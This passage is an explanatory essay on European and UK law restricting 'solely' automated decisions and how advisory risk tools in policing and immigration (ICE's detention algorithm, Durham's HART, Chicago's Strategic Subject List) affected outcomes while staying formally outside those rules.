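# How restrictions on automated decisions in policing and immigration were worked around in practice

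## 1978 to 2018: why the law restricts only "solely" automated decisions

Laws on automated decision-making limit what public bodies and companies may leave to a machine when they decide something about a person. In Europe these limits are part of data protection law, which governs how organisations may handle information about people. The central limit applies only to decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing, with no real human involvement, and that have serious consequences for the person concerned. It mostly does not cover advisory tools, meaning software whose output an official may accept or reject, at least on paper.

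Police forces and immigration services use a lot of advisory software. Some of it produces a risk score, which is a number, colour or category for how likely someone is to break a rule or do harm. Other systems sort visa applications or recommend whether to detain someone. The agencies have often described these systems as help for an official who makes the decision. If that description is accurate, the restriction does not apply. A workaround is an arrangement that keeps a tool's effect on people while leaving the tool outside a rule, whatever the motive. What an agency said about a tool, how the tool affected people's cases and whether anyone meant to avoid the law are separate questions, and answering one may not help answer the others.

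### What a score can change when a person still decides

Suppose a visa office runs a thousand applications through a triage tool, which is software that sorts cases into groups that then get different treatment. The tool marks each application green or red. An officer opens every file and signs every decision, so on paper the tool has decided nothing.

The colour can still have a considerable effect. It can determine the order in which staff handle files, so that red files wait while staff clear the green ones, and a student whose course begins in September may lose as much by a late visa as by a refusal. In policing, if a unit has time to visit thirty people a month, a ranked list of three hundred names largely determines who gets a visit. The colour can also determine who handles a file, with green files going to junior clerks and red ones to senior staff, who see little except difficult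 cases and come to expect trouble. It can also affect how much time staff have for each file, if the daily target is higher for one queue than for the other.

An office makes refusal the easy default if an officer who grants a red application must write a justification and get a manager to countersign it, while a refusal needs neither. Officials can have full power to override the tool's recommendation while the override rate, the share of cases in which they depart from it, is close to zero. Part of the reason may be automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

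The level of scrutiny also affects refusals, even when officers are unbiased. Suppose one in ten applications, both green and red, contains a fault that justifies refusal. Officers who spend five minutes on a green file find half of the faults, while those who spend thirty minutes on a red file find all of them. The office then refuses 5 per cent of green applicants and 10 per cent of red ones, although both groups had the same rate of faults and every officer correctly applied the rules to the evidence they had. Anyone who checked the tool against the refusal figures would conclude that it had picked out a group twice as risky. If the office fed those refusals back into the tool, the next version would mark the same sort of applicant red with more confidence.

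How much of this happens in a real office depends on how managers organize work around the tool, which nobody can learn by examining the software. The law instead developed around whether a human took part in the decision.

### France, 1978: one rule for judges and another for officials

The restriction began in France. Early in 1974 the press and public reacted strongly to government computer projects, including SAFARI, a plan to use a single identifier for each person across all public files. The prime minister barred departments from linking any more files without his permission and had the justice minister set up a commission. The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) found few cases in which computers had actually harmed anyone's liberties and thought the danger lay in the future. It wanted, in the words of one chapter title, to master computing without paralysing it. Another heading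 concerns the ability to dispute the "truths" that come out of computers.

The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), the final text that senators adopted that December, became law on 6 January 1978. Article 2 bars courts from basing any decision that involves an appraisal of human conduct on an automated profile of the person. It bars administrative and private decision-makers from doing so only when the profile is the *sole* basis ("pour seul fondement"). On the plain wording, a civil servant could therefore use a profile as one ground among several, but a judge could not.

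The most likely explanation for the gap is practical. Judges have to form their own view of a defendant, whereas government offices already worked from files and would go on doing so with computers. Police and immigration administration fell under the more permissive rule. Article 3 was broader. It gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind any automated processing whose results were used against them, even if the decision was not fully automated.

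For forty years, France kept stricter limits on judges than on everyone else. When its parliament adapted the law to new EU rules, the committee adopted *Amendement N° CL104* (Forteza, 2018), which again barred judges from basing an appraisal of behaviour on this kind of automated evaluation and barred everyone else only from using it as the sole basis for a decision.

### Article 15 and the human who defers

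Portugal and Spain wrote similar provisions into their laws in the early 1990s, but the idea spread widely only with Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) traces the drafting of that article back to the European Commission's first proposal, in 1990, which would have given people a right not to face a decision whose "sole basis" was a computer profile. The Commission worried that people would lose the ability to influence decisions about themselves if institutions dealt only with their "data shadow".

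In 1992 the Commission added the concern that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to the machine's result, which has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and abdicate responsibility. This is an odd reason for a rule about sole reliance on machines, because the person the Commission described still reads the output and signs the decision. The drafters had therefore identified deference to a score as a danger by 1992, but they chose wording that covers it only when the deference is complete.

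In its 1992 commentary, the Commission wrote that data processing could help someone to decide but could not be "the end of the matter". Its examples of forbidden practices included an employer rejecting an applicant solely because of a computerised psychological test, and an employer using such software to rank applicants in order of preference on the test alone. The rule was therefore meant to stop such rankings even though they come before anyone is hired or rejected. For loans, the Commission accepted that a good score could settle the matter but wanted a "flesh and blood" study where the score was bad.

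Bygrave argued that, read literally, "solely" would leave the rule covering nothing, since people write the programs. He therefore proposed a relative meaning: the rule applies when nobody exercises any real influence on the outcome, even if a person's name is formally on the decision. He added that calling a process "advice" would not by itself take it outside Article 15, though the process had to produce something its maker was likely to act on. But he doubted that the provision would achieve much. It applied only if several conditions were met together, and he compared it to a house of cards that current practice could topple quite easily.

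A woman whose car finance had at first fallen through because of a faulty credit report wanted to know how SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, had calculated her score. In January 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that she could learn which data SCHUFA had used but not the formula. The court relied partly on the German version of Article 15. It held that a decision is automated only if the body responsible for it acts exclusively on the score and makes no further check of substance. If a human still has to make the decision and the score is only a basis for it, the score prepares the decision but is not itself a decision.

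The bureau calculates the score by machine but doesn't make the decision, and the lender decides after an employee has looked at the file. This is awkward for the person scored, because neither organisation has made a solely automated decision, however closely the employee follows the score. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this gap in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling. An agency that buys or builds a risk score and gives it to its own officials can make the same argument without involving a second organisation.

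### "Solely or predominantly"

By then the EU was replacing the 1995 Directive. The Commission's 2012 proposal for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) kept "solely". The Parliament's civil liberties committee, working from a report by the German Green member Jan Philipp Albrecht, wanted a stricter rule for profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. According to the European Parliament's *Personal data protection* (2013), a summary of the committee's report, profiling with legal or similarly significant consequences could not be based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and would have to include a human assessment with an explanation of the result.

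The full Parliament adopted the committee's 207 amendments on 12 March 2014, about six weeks after the German judgment. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) sets the two versions of the article side by side. The Commission's wording made human assessment one possible safeguard, while the Parliament's required organisations to provide it even where a contract, a statute or the person's consent permitted the profiling. "Predominantly" would also have lowered the degree of machine influence at which the rule started to apply. To answer a complaint, an agency would have had to show how much of the outcome came from the officer and how much from the score, rather than just point to the officer who signed.

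That word was dropped in negotiations with the member states' governments, whose 2015 compromise text used only "solely", as does the 2016 GDPR. Negotiators give up wording for many reasons, so the deletion is weak evidence that anyone wanted to protect the use of scores that carry heavy weight in a decision. It is better evidence of the law's scope, because the legislators considered a wider threshold and enacted the narrower one. A lawyer for a police force or a visa office can fairly point this out.

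### Article 22 and the police rule beside it

The result is Article 22 of the GDPR, headed *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A claimant has to establish every element:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR has no definition of the word, so Bygrave's older question, whether a suggestion or a ranking can count, carries over.
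- The decision must rest solely on automated processing.
- It must have a legal effect or a similarly significant one.

In immigration, it is usually easy to show that a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which the EU's national data protection authorities revised and finalised in February 2018, list refusal of admission to a country among the legal effects. A similarly significant effect is one that could seriously alter a person's circumstances or choices, last a long time, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. A refused visa qualifies with little argument, but it is much harder to say whether a red mark on an application does.

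Article 22 makes exceptions for solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law that lays down suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, face further conditions. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the result and get a human to intervene. The authorities read the "right" in Article 22 as a prohibition, which protects people whether or not they invoke it. Under the 1995 Directive, Norway had given people a right to object, while Belgium had enacted a ban.

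The exceptions for contract and consent are of little use to a border service, so one that wants to automate decisions has two lawful options. It can ask the legislature for an authorising law with safeguards, which takes time and invites debate, or it can keep a person in the process, which may require only an internal instruction. This gives agencies a reason to prefer advisory tools even when every official acts in good faith.

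An advisory tool falls outside the GDPR's prohibition on solely automated decisions and the rights that come with its exceptions, but other parts of the regulation still apply. The definition of profiling covers "any form" of automated processing, with or without a human. Article 35 requires an impact assessment, a written study of the risks, when an organisation bases serious decisions on extensive profiling, and it does not limit this to "solely" automated decisions. Under Article 21, a person can object to profiling by a public authority.

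The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 governs personal data that authorities use to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, while ordinary visa decisions come under the GDPR. The European Parliament's *Personal data protection* (2014) gives the first-reading vote on the directive as 371 to 276, with 30 abstentions. Article 11 obliges member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an *adverse* legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. An EU framework decision of 2008 on police cooperation already contained a similar rule.

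In a separate opinion of November 2017, the Article 29 Working Party explained how it interpreted Article 11. Consent could never serve as a basis, because of the imbalance of power between the police and the person. Trivial effects did not count. The Working Party's typical example of an adverse effect was increased security measures or surveillance, and its example of a significant effect was a passenger being refused boarding because of a blacklist. The first example is important for triage because a high risk score tends to bring this kind of extra attention.

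Part 3 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 bars police from making a "significant decision based solely on automated processing" unless the law requires or authorises it. Where the law does, the force must tell the person in writing, and the person then has a month to ask for reconsideration or a new decision involving a human. UK visa decisions stayed under Article 22 until Parliament rewrote these rules in 2025. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, writes in *Right not to be subject to automated decision making* that solely automated decisions with an adverse outcome are "rarely used in the law enforcement context". That may be because officers make the decisions. It may also be because an officer is named as the final decision-maker in nearly every process, so hardly any police tool could count as making decisions "solely" by automated means.

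### What the authorities asked of a reviewer

Article 22 would be close to meaningless if a human signature were enough to satisfy it. The data protection authorities, through the Article 29 Working Party, wrote that an organisation cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement". A decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. Oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record in its impact assessment how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

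Under the same guidelines, a decision is not solely automated if a machine produces what is in effect a recommendation and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account before making the final decision. An organisation that cannot use any of the exceptions to Article 22 may lawfully stay outside it by redesigning its process to include significantly more human intervention. An agency that adds a real reviewer for this purpose is therefore doing what the regulators suggested, but it is difficult to distinguish from an agency whose named reviewer simply clicks a button to approve the machine's output.

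The guidelines on what data a reviewer should consider became slightly looser between draft and final text. The October 2017 draft, quoted in the European Federation of Data Protection Officers' *Comments on the Article 29 Working Party's proposal of guidelines*, had the reviewer consider "all the available input and output data". The law firm Allen & Overy complained in *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR* that this would add significant bureaucracy and that few people were qualified to assess the working of an algorithm. The final version says "all the relevant data" instead. Whether or not the complaints caused the change, the new phrase leaves organisations more room to judge what is relevant.

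The firm had a point about expertise, but if few people can assess an algorithm, then few of the officials who receive its scores can either, and their agreement with a score is weaker evidence that the score is right. Meaningful human involvement, in the full sense, is review by someone who has the authority, information and time to change the result, and who uses them. The 2018 test covers authority, competence and data, but it sets no minimum time per case and no override rate below which a review stops counting as meaningful. An official who departs from the tool once in a hundred cases has had some influence, but the wording leaves unclear whether the review was meaningful in the other ninety-nine. Guidance of this kind also does not bind courts.

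### Whether sorting is a decision

Everything so far concerns the person at the end of the process. A triage tool acts at the beginning, usually with nobody checking each case, so the first question is whether placing someone in the red group is itself a decision that significantly affects them.

Many officials would find it strange to require a statute for sorting cases. Every office with more work than its staff can handle sorts its cases, and did so by hand long before it had software. Sorting neither grants nor refuses anything. Applicants in the slow queue face the same legal test as those in the fast one, before officials with the same powers, and have whatever right of appeal the law provides. If each allocation of staff time needed a statute, agencies would lose an inexpensive way to clear simple cases quickly, and applicants with simple cases would wait longer. This position also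 has legal support, since the Commission accepted in 1992 that data processing could aid a decision, and the Working Party excluded trivial effects from the restriction.

The opposing view judges sorting by its effect on the person. In the visa office described above, the red group had twice the refusal rate of the green group for no reason except the colour. The authorities' own examples are also hard to reconcile with the idea that sorting is neutral. Besides the ranked job applicants of 1992 and the surveillance example of 2017, the 2018 guidelines describe an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications and uses software to remove the irrelevant ones and produce a shortlist. A human chooses from the shortlist, but the software alone has rejected everyone else. The guidelines treat the sift as automated decision-making that needs an exception.

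The ordinary-administration argument is strong where every file gets the same checks and the tool changes only the order in which officers open them, provided the delay is short and staff reach the bottom of the pile. It weakens quickly once the groups get different checks, different time or a different default answer, and it fails for anyone whose case no official ever reaches. Article 22 does not require agencies to test for these differences, but they could. An agency could put a random sample of red files in the green queue without telling the officers, then compare the sample's refusal rate with that of the remaining red files.

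## 2012 to 2022: the US detention tool that stopped recommending release

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is the agency that arrests and detains people whom the US government wants to deport. Immigration law required it to judge each person individually when deciding on detention, but did not ban it from automating those decisions.

ICE must decide within 48 hours of an arrest whether to hold the person while the deportation case goes on. Congress has made detention mandatory for some groups, such as people with certain criminal convictions. For everyone else, officers may keep the person in custody, set a bond of at least $1,500, or release them without payment. A regulation lets officers release them if they show that they would not endanger people or property and would probably appear at later hearings. In *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), a ruling on ICE's New York office, Judge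 Alvin Hellerstein cites a 1991 Supreme Court decision that took similar wording to require "some level of individualized determination", and a 1993 decision that lets agencies use reasonable presumptions and generic rules.

ICE could therefore rely heavily on software, as long as someone considered the person's own case. An officer who detained everyone without considering their individual cases would break the rule even if no software was involved. US rules based on how much a tool influences a decision came years later.

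### From an arrest to a recommendation

ICE piloted its software, the Risk Classification Assessment, in Baltimore and Washington in July 2012 and had extended it nationwide by the end of January 2013. Officials presented it as a way to tie detention to risk and make decisions consistent between offices. Officers had to run it for nearly every adult they took into custody.

The scoring rules stayed secret for years. In 2014 the legal scholar Kate Evans, the political scientist Robert Koulish and several colleagues requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, replied that it had no such records. The group sued, settled in January 2017 and received more than 1,700 pages and a spreadsheet of rules and scores. Evans and Koulish (2020) used this material to reconstruct the algorithm in *Manipulating Risk*. They had also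 asked for the evidence behind the choice of factors and weights but received none.

The system adds up points by fixed rules. An officer first asks about illness, disability, pregnancy, sole care of a child and other vulnerabilities. The software then checks the immigration charges to see whether detention is mandatory.

The tool then calculates a public-safety score, mostly from criminal records. In the first version, the offence that had brought the person to ICE's attention added 2 to 7 points, depending on severity. Past convictions added more, with a discount for age, and suspected gang membership added 7. A charge of drunk driving or domestic violence, even without a conviction, also added 7, the same as intentional homicide. Up to 4 points in total meant low risk, 5 to 11 medium, and 12 or more high.

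The flight-risk score relied largely on an interview. Ties to the United States lowered the score, by two points for a spouse or child with US citizenship and by one point each for living with close family, spending six months at the same address and having a lawyer. A final deportation order with no appeal pending added five points. A total of −5 or lower meant low risk, −4 to 1 medium, and 2 or more high.

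The software then looked up the two levels in a grid. It recommended release only if both were low. If either was high, it recommended detention with a bond of $1,000 for each point of the combined scores. For other combinations, it made no recommendation and left the decision to a supervisor. It recommended detention without bond only for people in the mandatory groups and those who had returned after deportation.

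Suppose ICE arrests a man after a traffic offence, which gives him 2 points and a low public-safety level. He has a daughter who is a US citizen, lives with his family and has been at the same address for two years, and nothing else in his file counts for or against him. His flight score is −4, which is medium, so a supervisor decides. If he had a lawyer, his score would be −5 and the software would recommend release.

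An officer could add comments on the result, and a supervisor then made the final decision. The supervisor's screen showed the person's age, nationality, risk levels and recommendation. Supervisors could open the detailed factors but did not have to. They had to write a justification to depart from a recommendation, but not to detain or release someone when the software had left the decision to them.

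### Fitting the tool to the officers

In February 2013, supervisors were overriding about a quarter of the software's recommendations. Drunk driving charges were a common reason, because some field offices detained everyone who had one, while the software recommended a bond.

ICE responded by changing the scoring. In January 2014 it told field offices that the new version would bring recommendations closer to the decisions officers were already making, and that it expected fewer overrides. The new version lowered the maximum score for a low public-safety risk from 4 points to 3 and rated most drug possession as more severe, so that one recent conviction for it ruled out a release recommendation. It also gave more credit for family and a settled home. The man with the traffic offence would now score −9 for flight risk, and the software would recommend his release.

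Evans and Koulish found no sign that people whom ICE rated low risk and released later committed crimes. ICE had changed the tool's ratings because supervisors disagreed with them. This makes override rates harder to use as evidence, because an agency can lower them by adjusting the tool until its recommendations match what officials already do.

The next major revision, in February 2015, followed the Obama administration's decision to make recent arrivals a high priority for deportation. Anyone who had entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now got 14 flight-risk points, and 9 points were enough for a high rating. Family ties earned at most a point each, and having a lawyer earned nothing. If the man in the example had crossed the border in 2012, the software would still recommend his release. If he had crossed in the spring of 2014, with the same daughter, home and offence,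 it would rate him a high flight risk and leave the decision to a supervisor. Recent arrivals may well have fewer ties on average, but the earlier versions had measured those ties directly.

The 2015 revision also stopped the tool from recommending bond for anyone. For most people who would have received that recommendation, it now recommended detention without bond. They were still legally eligible for bond, and supervisors could still set one.

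In June 2017, under the Trump administration, ICE removed the release recommendation too. The software could then only recommend detention without bond or leave the decision to a supervisor. The evidence for this change is less direct, because the scoring documents that Evans and Koulish obtained do not cover it and the two rely on a Reuters investigation, but case records from New York support it. The plaintiffs in the later lawsuit say, in the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, that the 2017 version rated longstanding residents as high risks.

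### What the New York records show

The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) had to sue ICE to get the New York office's records, according to the NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*. The best-known figures from those records appear in the complaint for the lawsuit that followed, published by The Intercept as *ACLU Complaint Against ICE for Running Rigged Detainee Release Algorithm* (2020). According to the complaint, ICE released about 47 per cent of people it rated low risk between 2013 and June 2017, and 3 per cent from then until September 2019.

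According to a sworn analysis of the records by David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, ICE released 348 of the 874 people rated low on both scales in the first period and set a bond for another 61, a total of 47 per cent. In the second period it released 9 of 322 and set a bond for 3, a total of just under 4 per cent. The complaint's figure of 3 per cent matches the releases alone.

The yearly counts below show an earlier fall that those two periods hide. They come from the same records, as analysed in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020), and cover people whom the law did not require ICE to detain. The last column covers only those whom the software rated low on both scales. The 2019 figures are for part of the year.

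| Year | Bond recommended | Release recommended | Left to supervisor | Bond set | Released | Low-risk people detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,341 | 61 | 1,181 | 1,112 | 960 | 44% |
| 2014 | 580 | 292 | 966 | 559 | 1,025 | 35% |
| 2015 | 26 | 80 | 381 | 45 | 116 | 76% |
| 2016 | 0 | 83 | 341 | 1 | 84 | 61% |
| 2017 | 0 | 148 | 456 | 4 | 73 | 86% |
| 2018 | 0 | 0 | 440 | 1 | 51 | 96% |
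| 2019 | 0 | 5 | 178 | 1 | 37 | 96% |

The scoring changed between versions of the software, so the low-risk group is not quite the same in each. The group is also small, at roughly 120 people in 2016. Even so, detention of low-risk people doubled in 2015, two years before the change the lawsuit is best known for.

The complaint also alleges that after mid-2017 the New York office departed from fewer than one per cent of detention recommendations. The yearly totals allow a rough check. In 2018 the software recommended detention for 2,848 people and left 440 to supervisors, and the office released 52 people, with or without a bond. Even if the software had recommended detention for all 52, supervisors would have departed from less than 2 per cent of its detention recommendations. At least 388 of the 440 people left to supervisors, or 88 per cent, also stayed in detention.

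### The class action

The NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, filed the class action on 28 February 2020 on behalf of Jose Velesaca, a New York resident whom ICE was holding without bond. A court could not review ICE's discretionary decision about any one detainee, so the lawyers challenged what they called a "No-Release Policy". They argued that ICE's New York office had stopped making individual decisions. Detainees could ask an immigration judge for bond, but they waited weeks or months for a hearing.

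ICE denied that any such policy existed. A deputy director of the New York office swore that officers considered every person individually. He said the release rate was low because most arrests involved a conviction or pending charge (2,108 of 2,477 in fiscal year 2019) and because missed hearings had risen nationwide. ICE's lawyers added that a supervisor made the final decision "after using a computerized risk assessment tool". They also pointed out that the software had been leaving more decisions to supervisors, and presented this as a sign of more human judgement.

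Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction on 31 March 2020. In his written opinion, he noted that ICE had not claimed that the people it arrested changed markedly around 2017, and that the record showed more arrests of people without a criminal background. The agency, he wrote, "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". ICE's explanation also cannot account for the people whom the agency's own software had rated low on both scales.

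The ruling was preliminary, so the judge found only that the plaintiffs were likely to prove the policy existed. He ordered the New York office not to apply stricter release practices than it had used before 6 June 2017. The order did not mention the software, and did not need to, because the legal wrong was the lack of individual decisions.

ICE was right that a supervisor signed every decision and could order release, so the software remained advisory throughout. But ICE had cut the software's possible recommendations from four in 2013 to two by 2018, detention without bond and a referral. In New York, referrals usually ended in detention too, so both recommendations usually led to detention in practice. The 2013 and 2018 versions would count the same under a test based only on whether an official makes the final decision.

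The two sides went on arguing about compliance. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker* records that the government appealed in July 2020 and withdrew the appeal in October, and that the plaintiffs asked the court in December to enforce the injunction. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025), a settlement of 10 March 2022 required ICE to make individualized custody decisions. In March 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers alleged that ICE had broken it, with one release and no bonds in New York between January 2024 and February 2025. Most of those months fell under the Biden administration, so if the figures are right, President Trump's return can't fully explain why there were so few releases and bonds.

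### Whether the policy or the tool kept people in detention

The software may have had very little effect. On this reading, the Trump administration wanted to detain nearly everyone, officers complied, and ICE then edited the software to match. Much of the evidence from 2017 supports this. In February, the Department of Homeland Security told officers to stop exempting any category of deportable people from enforcement. Koulish and Evans found that supervisors' override rate for people with a low public-safety level rose from about 15 per cent that month to almost 40 per cent in May, before ICE removed the release recommendation in June. Over the whole year, the software recommended release for 148 people, and at least 71 of them stayed in detention without bond.

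Most releases had never depended on a release recommendation. In 2013 the New York office released 960 people, and the software had recommended release for 61. Removing that recommendation could not by itself have stopped supervisors from releasing the others.

The bond figures are harder to explain in this way. The office set 559 bonds in 2014. In February 2015 the software stopped recommending them, and the office set 45 that year and one in 2016. Neither the statute nor the supervisors' powers had changed, and the Trump administration was still two years away. An unwritten instruction to stop setting bonds would produce the same numbers, so the evidence that the software influenced decisions is good but not conclusive.

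Until the June 2017 change, a supervisor who detained someone against a release recommendation had to give written reasons. Afterwards no one had to justify detaining a low-risk person, but a supervisor who released someone against a detention recommendation still had to explain why. The override rate fell at once. Judged by that rate alone, officers and software agreed closely, even though the office was detaining more low-risk people than before.

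Records from other field offices could help separate the two causes. ICE changed the software for the whole country, but the lawsuit alleged a blanket policy only in New York. If an office without such a policy also stopped releasing low-risk people after June 2017, that would suggest the software mattered. If it kept releasing them, the New York policy would be the better explanation.

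## 2013 to 2026: police risk scores described as decision support

Police in Durham, Chicago and Spain used software that placed people in risk groups, whereas ICE's software recommended what to do with a person. Because the police scores proposed no action, they were easier to describe as "decision support". What happened next depended on the force's own rules or on officers' habits, and the scores affected people through other documents, such as the entry rules of a rehabilitation programme, a charging policy or a list of protective measures.

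### Durham: 509 votes on each suspect

In England and Wales, a custody officer decides after an arrest whether to charge, bail or release the suspect, or to deal with the offence without a prosecution. In 2016 Durham Constabulary introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to inform that decision. It had built the tool with Geoffrey Barnes of the University of Cambridge. The fullest account is *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016), which reports the results of a test that Sheena Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, carried out for a master's degree at Cambridge.

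HART forecast whether a suspect would offend in the next two years. "High" meant a serious offence, such as murder, robbery or a sexual or firearms offence. "Moderate" meant only lesser offences, and "low" meant none. The model was a random forest, a set of decision trees whose most common prediction becomes the forecast. Barnes built each of the 509 trees from a random sample of about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012, using random selections from 34 predictors.

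Most predictors described the person's criminal history. Others included age, gender, postcode and the number of intelligence reports the police held on the person. The tool counted those reports whether or not they were true. Suspects in the high-risk group had 71 reports on average, and those in the low-risk group had fewer than two.

The model could rate a suspect "high" on a lopsided vote or a very close one. When Urwin ran old cases through it, one man received 414 votes for high, 87 for moderate and 8 for low. According to the WIRED UK article *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*, a court later convicted him of murder. Another suspect, also rated "high", received 248 votes for high and 242 for moderate, and had no further arrest in the next two years.

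### The errors Durham preferred

Durham considered it by far the worst mistake to give a low rating to someone who then committed a serious offence. Barnes weighted the model against that error, which led to more false alarms. Oswald and Urwin told Parliament in their April 2017 *Written evidence* that the tool's design overestimated risk.

Urwin checked the model against 14,882 custody events from 2013, which Barnes had not used to build it, and followed each suspect for two years. Her results, converted to a group of 1,000 events, were:

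| Forecast | Serious offence followed | Only lesser offences followed | No offence followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 63 | 100 | 22 | 185 |
| Moderate | 49 | 325 | 136 | 510 |
| Low | 7 | 58 | 240 | 305 |

The forecast was right in 62.8 per cent of cases, below the model's estimate of 68.5 per cent. Rating every suspect as moderate risk would have been right in 48 per cent of cases.

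Urwin emphasised another figure, that the force could be 98 per cent sure of avoiding the worst error if officers followed the tool. This refers only to the low-risk group, where 7 of 305 suspects went on to commit a serious offence. It is less impressive than it sounds, because 88 per cent of all suspects did not commit one either. The difference between about 2 per cent in the low-risk group and 12 per cent overall is still useful.

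The high-risk group is more troublesome because only a third of the people in it committed a serious offence. A custody officer who sees "high risk" might reasonably think such an offence is likely. Durham's police force had already made a policy choice to prefer false alarms before any officer opened a file.

"Offence" in these figures also means arrest. Urwin examined three suspects whom the model had rated low risk and who were then counted as serious offenders. Police took no further action against two of them, and a court acquitted the third. Some of the predictions counted as the model's worst errors may therefore have been correct.

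### What custody officers did with the forecast

At first, for seven weeks in autumn 2016, officers had to enter their own forecasts without seeing HART's, which gave Urwin 888 pairs to compare. Officers and HART agreed in 56 per cent of them. They disagreed most about dangerous suspects. Of the 134 people HART rated high risk, officers had given only 14 the same rating. Officers chose moderate risk in 64 per cent of cases, perhaps to avoid being badly wrong in either direction.

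Few agencies have a record like this of what officials thought before a score could influence them. If Durham had then published how often officers acted on a high rating once they could see it, the difference would have shown how far the tool changed their minds. In December 2017 a committee chair asked Urwin whether custody sergeants ever overrode the tool. She said they did, but she had no figures. According to the transcript published by the UK Parliament, she called the tool "decision support" and doubted that an algorithm could make the decision in that setting.

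The rating nevertheless affected whether suspects could join Checkpoint, an experimental Durham programme that offered help with problems such as addiction or homelessness. Those who completed it avoided a criminal conviction. Officers read suspects a script saying that taking part might "change your life forever". According to the WIRED UK article, only people rated moderate could join. The campaign group Fair Trials also says, in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*, that a high rating ruled a person out.

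Urwin told MPs that sergeants did sometimes put people on the programme against the forecast, which suggests the barrier was less firm. But she also accepted that the entry criteria could exclude suitable people while the experiment lasted. If the barrier was firm, a false alarm denied the suspect a chance to avoid prosecution, even if the sergeant weighed everything else with an open mind. The sergeant would still decide whether to charge, but the score would already have removed the main alternative. Calling the score "decision support" doesn't settle whether UK law would treat that removal as a decision in its own right, which is the same question that sorting raises elsewhere.

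There is little sign that Durham called HART decision support to escape the law. The force published the tool's error rates, offered to show the algorithm to a regulator and asked for national guidance. Oswald, Grace, Urwin and Barnes (2018) argued in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* that HART could only support officers because it lacked some data available to them, such as national police records. They also drew up ALGO-CARE, a checklist for other forces, in which the first letter stands for "advisory". In the version they sent to Parliament, Oswald and Urwin advised forces to consider whether supposedly advisory assessments have "undue influence" in practice, and noted that rights over automated decisions may apply if the tool determines the outcome.

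Durham has never released the numbers that would show whether it did so itself. It told Fair Trials, in reply to a freedom of information request, that it had assessed 12,200 people, some of them several times, and had given 3,292 high ratings, about 15 per cent of all ratings. If the tool was as accurate as in Urwin's test, about 2,200 of those high ratings went to people who did not go on to commit a serious offence. Durham did not say how many people entered Checkpoint or how many it prosecuted after a rating.

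According to Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, the force stopped using HART in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep refreshing the model and to meet ethical and legal requirements. Fair Trials says it was in use until 2021. By then, a study of suspects from 2016 and 2017 had found that HART was right in 53.8 per cent of cases and custody officers in 52.2 per cent. Fair Trials compared HART's result to flipping a coin, which is unfair because the forecast had three possible answers. The comparison with the officers is more damaging, because a gain of 1.6 percentage points is small for a system that needed constant maintenance and oversight.

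### Chicago: from possible victims to suspects

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders a Strategic Subject List of 426 people it considered at high risk of gun violence. Unlike Durham's rating, which had one stated use, the list at first had no stated use beyond telling commanders whom to watch. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated this pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

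The list used a simple model to estimate how much more likely a person was than others to become a homicide victim, with a ceiling of "500+". For each person with an arrest record, researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology counted the people arrested alongside them who had later died by homicide. They also counted homicide victims one step further away, such as someone arrested with a friend of the person but never with the person. They used five years of arrests, gave more weight to recent ones, and made the score rise faster as the links added up. Police staff then edited the list by hand and left off some people with very high scores.

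Commanders received no specific instructions on what to do with the names. In more than two-thirds of the 48 presentations the RAND team watched at the department's performance meetings, nobody mentioned the list. One suggestion from senior officers was to stop arresting listed people for minor offences and look for ways to detain them for longer. Most districts only told officers to contact listed people, either at home or when officers came across them.

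Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. The list did not protect the people it was supposed to identify as potential victims. Over the following year, they were neither more nor less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Homicides in the city fell, but the decline had begun before the list existed. The evaluators suggested that some officers had used the list as a source of leads when they had a shooting to solve. The listed people may also have been involved in more shootings, since their risk scores remained higher than the comparison group's even after the groups were weighted to match, although the analysis adjusted for this too.

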